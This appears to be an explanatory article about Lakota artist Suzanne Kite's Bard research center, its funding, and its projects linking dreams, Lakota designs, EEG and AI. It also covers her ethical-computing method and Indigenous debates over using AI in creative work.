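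Candice Hopkins, the director of Forge Project, gave a third account in 2025, when she told Benallie that Forge had been working with artist-led research centers at Bard that "completely lost all of their federal support" after winning a grant. Kite's center fits because an artist leads it and Forge is one of its partners, but Hopkins spoke of "centers" in the plural and did not name any.

The cancellation list is the best evidence of what the NEH had paid by April 2025, because it is the agency's own record and gives an exact figure. It does not cover later NEH payments or Bard's spending from other sources. The center still calls itself an NEH research center on its website, and CCS Bard uses similar wording in Kite's biography. That title came with the 2024 award, so using it does not show that the center has received the money.

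### Other support

In July 2025, three months after the cancellation, Bard College announced that the center had won a private grant of $93,000 from the Wagner Foundation, a Massachusetts foundation that supports health, economic opportunity and the arts. The grant is for one project, *Cosmologyscape*, a public artwork about dreams by Kite and the artist Alisha B. Wormsley. It is less than a fifth of the NEH award and could not replace it, because the NEH award was supposed to support the whole center, including its symposia, teaching modules and book.

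The center is also a pod in a program with far more money, nearly all of it Canadian. The partnership grant alone is worth $2.5 million, according to Bard College's announcement of Kite's appointment as codirector, but the college does not say how much of that grant or the main grant goes to her center.

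## What does Kite's center research, and what has come of it?

The center mainly studies dreaming, especially how dreams become designs in Lakota quillwork and beadwork. Kite also wants to know what it would take to build an ethical computer, a question she took up several years before the center opened.

### A computer built like a sweat lodge

Kite published her method as "How to Build Anything Ethically", a chapter of the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*, which Lewis edited (2020). Her cousin Corey Stover and her aunt Melita Stover Janis co-wrote its main example, with notes from Scott Benesiinaabandan. They want people to build things in what Lakota people call a Good Way, following protocols for thinking seven generations ahead. Kite wrote that the teachings came from her family.

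The example is the sweat lodge, a structure of willow poles and hides in which people pray and sing around heated stones. Kite goes through eleven steps in making and using a lodge, and matches each with a step for a device that could run an AI:

| Step | Sweat lodge | Computing device |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticing | A learner first tends the fire for someone else's lodge | Builders study with knowledge keepers who understand computing, ethics and mining |
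| Need | A family or community needs a place for prayer, ceremony or medicine | Builders explain why they need the device |
| Stakeholders | Humans, animals, plants, stones and spirits | Communities near the mines and transport routes, makers, users, the environment and the raw materials themselves |
| Raw materials | Builders offer tobacco for whatever they take, even water | Builders pay fair wages, repair the land and look for ways to avoid newly mined material |
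| Construction | Builders pray each time they tie the poles together | Designers give the circuit layout a symbolic meaning as well as a function |
| Internal components | Fire keepers prepare the fire that heats the stones | Builders take special care with the processor and memory |
| Waking up | Singers ask the spirits of the stones for help | A programmer starts the software |
| Algorithm | Songs do the most complex work | Developers design the code and training data in a Good Way too |
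| Transformation | Stones, fire and water make steam | Electric current becomes information that people can understand |
| Announcement | The community holds a feast for the new object's spirit | Makers name the computer and tell its stakeholders why it exists |
| Death | The materials go back to the earth or to another use | Makers design for repair, reuse and recycling |

Some of these parallels are looser than others. Comparing a song to an algorithm would not change how anyone writes software, but following the rows on stakeholders and raw materials would change what a company could buy.

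Those two rows depend on Lakota ontology. Chronogram, a Hudson Valley magazine that reported on the center's March 2026 open house, explains that *wakȟáŋ*, sometimes translated as "sacred", is closer to a mystery that moves through everyone, and that anything may carry it, including a stone. Lakota people call the heated stones in a sweat lodge Grandfathers and Grandmothers, and they mean it literally. Kite sees a computer as stones that companies have dug up, refined and assembled without any protocol. She asks readers to consider at what point they start to respect a material, but not to think of the computer as sacred.

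Someone who cares about miners and rivers could accept most of her rules without sharing this ontology, because fair wages, repairable devices and cleaning up after mining are familiar demands. The ontology matters more where a mine harms no people. Ordinary reviewers might approve a mine in an empty desert, but Kite would still ask what the builders were giving the earth in exchange for the metal. Stover adds a stricter test: people should not take what they cannot replace in a reasonable time. Almost all mining would fail it, because ore takes so long to form.

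Kite proposes eight "protocol streams" for a whole AI system, covering areas such as data collection, software architecture, payment and oversight. Builders would ask eleven questions in each stream, including who the elders and knowledge keepers are and how the owners of the raw material get paid. The chapter has no procedure for resolving conflicts among the 88 answers, such as when one community wants the jobs at a mine and its neighbors want the mine closed.

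Kite wrote that some of her ideas are impossible today, that others need research money, and that some would require a radical change in how technology companies operate. She repeated this warning almost word for word three years later, in the abstract for a talk, University of Waterloo's *How to Build Anything Ethically* (2023). A teaching unit based on the talk, CUNY's *What's the Art in Artificial Intelligence?*, has students apply the eleven questions to AI or another invention. There is no public example of a computer built by following the whole method.

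### Brain recordings during beadwork

In the center's most conventionally scientific project, researchers use its EEG machine to record people's brain activity while they bead. According to Chronogram, they are testing whether beading puts people into a state like dreaming, and they use machine learning to interpret the recordings faster. In the 2026 essay *Handdreamers’ Role in the Reforming of the Pupil*, Kite says she is interested in the rhythms of attention at the moment when a form takes on meaning. She does not regard this as extracting anyone's thoughts.

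The hypothesis makes sense within Lakota art, where designs may come from dreams and visions, including waking visions. But it depends heavily on what counts as dreaming. Kite told Chronogram that dreaming "could be a flow state", the absorption people feel in a skilled task, but that it comes "from another realm through the body into our consciousness". An EEG might show that brain activity during beading resembles that of the drowsy minutes before sleep, but it could not show where a design comes from. If any flow state counts as dreaming, the hypothesis is very likely to be confirmed, because beading is skilled and absorbing work.

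A convincing test would compare beading with another kind of handwork, such as sewing on buttons, and with rest and the onset of sleep in the same people. The researchers would also have to separate brain rhythms from the electrical noise that moving eyes and muscles produce. The study is still in progress, and its sample size, any controls, any findings and any dataset are not public.

There is also a paper on a related system, Oneiris. Its first author, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin, is a postdoctoral researcher at Bard, according to *Ecotones of the Mind*, by Bellemare-Pepin and Estarellas. *Oneiris*, a summary of the paper by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes an interactive art installation in which a participant recounts a dream and sketches it. CLIP, an AI model that compares pictures with text, finds the Lakota symbols that match most closely. A language model then writes a prompt,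 and an image generator turns it into a changing dreamscape. Readings from a commercial EEG headband, including signs of the state between waking and sleep, alter the picture in real time.

CLIP was originally trained on captioned images from the internet. If the team used it unchanged, its matches between dreams and Lakota symbols depended partly on web captions, a kind of source the program's directors consider too narrow. The Oneiris paper does not provide the evidence missing for the beadwork study, because the two are separate projects.

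### From dreams to scores and stones

Much of Kite's recent art starts with a "shape kit" by the Lakota designer Sadie Red Wing. It contains geometric signs, such as those for feathers, houses, lightning and clouds, that Lakota women traditionally used in quillwork. Artists repeat, combine and mirror the signs to build larger designs, which can recount family history as well as dreams. According to the art magazine Esse, Kite used a pattern of stones in *Iron Road* (2021) to tell how her great-great-great-great-grandmother escaped the massacre at Wounded Knee.

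For a later group of works, Kite recorded her dreams for three months. *List Projects 31* (2025), an exhibition brochure from the MIT List Visual Arts Center, describes how she translated the dreams into shapes with Red Wing's kit. Each week, she sent the designs to an embroidery machine in a New York gallery, which stitched them onto a long roll of black fabric. She then rearranged the designs into one compact score, which became an arrangement of stones on a mirrored floor, an animated video and a piece for full orchestra. The Tucson Symphony Orchestra first played the piece in September 2024. At seven points, the musicians repeat a passage until they reach a dreamlike state.

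It is unclear how much of the translation a computer did. NBCU Academy's *How Indigenous Engineers Are Using AI to Preserve Their Culture* credits machine learning, but the MIT brochure mentions only the shape kit at that step. In an earlier work, from 2021, people did the translation. Kite asked each of the four members of the ensemble Third Coast Percussion to represent one dream with the kit, and a designer combined the results into a score.

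The center now also studies the symbols as a possible language. Kite writes that its researchers examine how symbols cluster, repeat and change across accounts of dreams. They represent each symbol as an embedding, a list of numbers that places related symbols close together, much as language models do with words. Embeddings suit Lakota designs in one respect, because they can be built from a record of which symbols occur together, without a definition of each one. The designs would be hard to define in a dictionary, since a maker may put a design from a dream on a bag and give it to someone else, who then has to contemplate what it means.

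But such a record has to be large to be informative. If most of it came from Kite's own dreams, the resulting grammar would describe how one artist uses the symbols, not how Lakota women have used them over generations. The public results so far are artworks and performances. The center has not released a grammar, dataset or software from the language research.

### Cosmologyscape

Cosmologyscape lets the public do something similar with their own dreams. Kite and Alisha B. Wormsley developed it from workshops that began in 2020. Visitors to Kite's 2025 exhibition in Santa Fe scanned a code and entered details of a recent dream on a website. According to Albuquerque Journal's *Suzanne Kite’s 'Dreaming with AI' at MoCNA invites play and reflection*, an AI program then translated the dream's emotions and story structure into abstract patterns, which the gallery projected as an animation. The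 program also recommended a herbal tea, such as chamomile for the reviewer's anxious dream.

The patterns use 26 Black and Lakota symbols and form the squares of a digital quilt. Wormsley picked symbols connected to her family that she believes are older than the Atlantic slave trade. Kite told Elimelech, in *The jittery quilt we dream in*, that the artists want strangers to make meaning together and are not trying to teach Lakota culture. The tea gives participants something in return for their dreams, which makes this the clearest case of Kite putting reciprocity into software.

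In 2026 the artists took the project to the Wagner Foundation's gallery, where dreams from people in the Boston area became textiles and mural-sized graphics. Students from the University of Manitoba helped make the furniture. Chronogram also mentions a second machine-learning tool, which turns dreams into shapes for sculptural benches so that, as Kite put it, "you can rest on the data".

Cosmologyscape is both an exhibited artwork and a working online tool. The artists have not published its code or explained how it assigns symbols to a dream, so outsiders would have to try it to find out whether similar dreams produce similar patterns. According to Elimelech, the project destroys participants' data after use. This protects their privacy but would prevent researchers from checking the translations against the original dreams.

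### Small models and wearables

Kite has built body interfaces for performances since 2013 and has used machine learning since 2017, according to InterAccess' *Kite*. One interface is a long braid of artificial hair with sensors and wiring inside, which she built with James Hurwitz and expanded with Devin Ronneberg. When she moves or touches the braid, machine-learning software turns the sensor data into changes in light, sound and video. Such a model can be far smaller than a chatbot because it only has to respond to one performer's movements.

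In the 2019 performance *Pȟehíŋ kiŋ líla akhíšoke (Her hair was heavy)*, a braid controls the playback of paranoid, rambling text generated by a GPT, a type of language model trained on large amounts of writing. Another algorithm changes the video behind Kite in response to the sound. These systems have produced performances and installations, but no model or training data that other researchers can download.

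Kite has also proposed a small model of her own for Lakota designs, to find out whether it is possible to dream alongside a computer. Creative Capital's *Ohutkan / Wachacha Wiwihanble (Dreaming Roots / Blooms)* describes her plan to interview designers, linguists and elders and then train a simple system to associate designs with Lakota words. While Kite slept on a hill in South Dakota, a wearable computer would send her EEG data to the system, which would generate new designs from it. She would recreate the designs there in stones and prairie flowers, near her future burial plot.

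This is the most detailed public plan for the AI wearables associated with Kite in 2023, when she received her Creative Capital award, according to Southwest Contemporary (2025). Creative Capital still lists the project as in progress. Work under the center's 2024 federal award was also supposed to guide the design of wearables, but no finished device from either plan is public. The braid is a working wearable, but it is older than both plans. Oneiris uses a headband that anyone can buy.

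### Environmental costs and data storage

Three MBA students at the center are trying to calculate the environmental impact of AI and data storage, which they have found very hard to do. A full account would have to cover computer chips from mining to disposal, as well as how much electricity and water data centers use, which companies often do not disclose. The students have not published any figures. Kite's method needs such figures because builders cannot properly compensate a place for damage that nobody has measured.

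The data storage project is still a plan. In March 2026, the center hoped to develop its own storage protocols, modelled on the work of Māori researchers, over the coming year. Participants' brain and dream data would be stored on sovereign Indigenous land, under rules set by elders, rather than on corporate servers in a desert, where cooling takes enormous amounts of water. Kite argues that communities should govern the datasets and EEG traces that come from them.

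That principle is easy to apply to recordings of Lakota beaders, but the center also works with Bard students and members of the public. It is unclear which community would govern an EEG from a student who belongs to none of the center's partner communities, or whether that student could overrule the elders and have the recording deleted. The center has not announced a site for the data or published the rules.

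### Should Indigenous people use AI?

Kite prefers building new systems to criticizing old ones, but she has doubts about the old ones too. In her 2026 essay, she writes that the best-funded AI systems became commercially viable by mimicking human language, and she doubts that mimicry implies "goodness or truth for an entire community". She also told NBCU Academy that she tries to resist "Western personification of AI". Her proposal to treat AI as kin doesn't require personifying it, because in her view a stone can be a relative without being anything like a person, and the same could be true of a computer.

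Other Indigenous people object to using AI in creative work at all. Sinclair, an Anishinaabe columnist, wrote in September 2026 that computers used to help people express their own creativity but now come with programs that write essays for them. He calls AI "basically theft" because the original creators never agreed to this.

Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old model from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, has a more personal reason to worry. O'Malley reports in *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (2026) that Morgan-Banke now competes with computer-generated models for jobs. Morgan-Banke, who also specializes in Indigenous formline design and studies neuroscience, said AI is exciting for analyzing scientific data but "horrifying" in creative fields. On that view, machine learning would be well used in the EEG study but not in much of Kite's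 art.

Kite has responded to critics of Indigenous people who use AI, though not to Sinclair by name. She told Chronogram that Indigenous people face a double standard, in which others first criticize them for adopting anything modern, as though being Indigenous ruled it out, and then hold them to stricter ethics than everyone else. She is right that it would be unfair to expect Lakota artists to give up tools their critics use every day. But this does not answer Sinclair's objection, which applies to anyone who uses AI.

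A better answer to him would be to show where the data came from, which differs among Kite's projects. People choose to submit their dreams to Cosmologyscape, but it is not public what data its AI program learned from. The planned system for Lakota designs would start with interviews. But her 2019 performance used text from GPT, and Oneiris uses an image generator. Developers usually train these kinds of models on vast amounts of other people's work, mostly without asking. Someone following Kite's own method would count those people as stakeholders and ask how the builders are compensating them.

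Kite also co-wrote a submission on AI, creativity and cultural rights with Dumas, Bellemare-Pepin and Karim Jerbi. Dumas (2025) reported that the UN Human Rights Office had cited it.

Some Indigenous leaders have decided that the benefits are worth the criticism. *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol* (Di Liscia, 2026) covers a collaboration between the Yawanawa people of the Brazilian Amazon and Anadol, an artist known for abstract works made with AI. Their piece *The Forest Remembers* debuted at Art Basel Miami Beach in December 2026, even though many people see AI as a threat to Indigenous lands. Kite advises developers to ask Indigenous communities "what kind of AI they want", and the Yawanawa leaders and Morgan-Banke would probably give very different answers.
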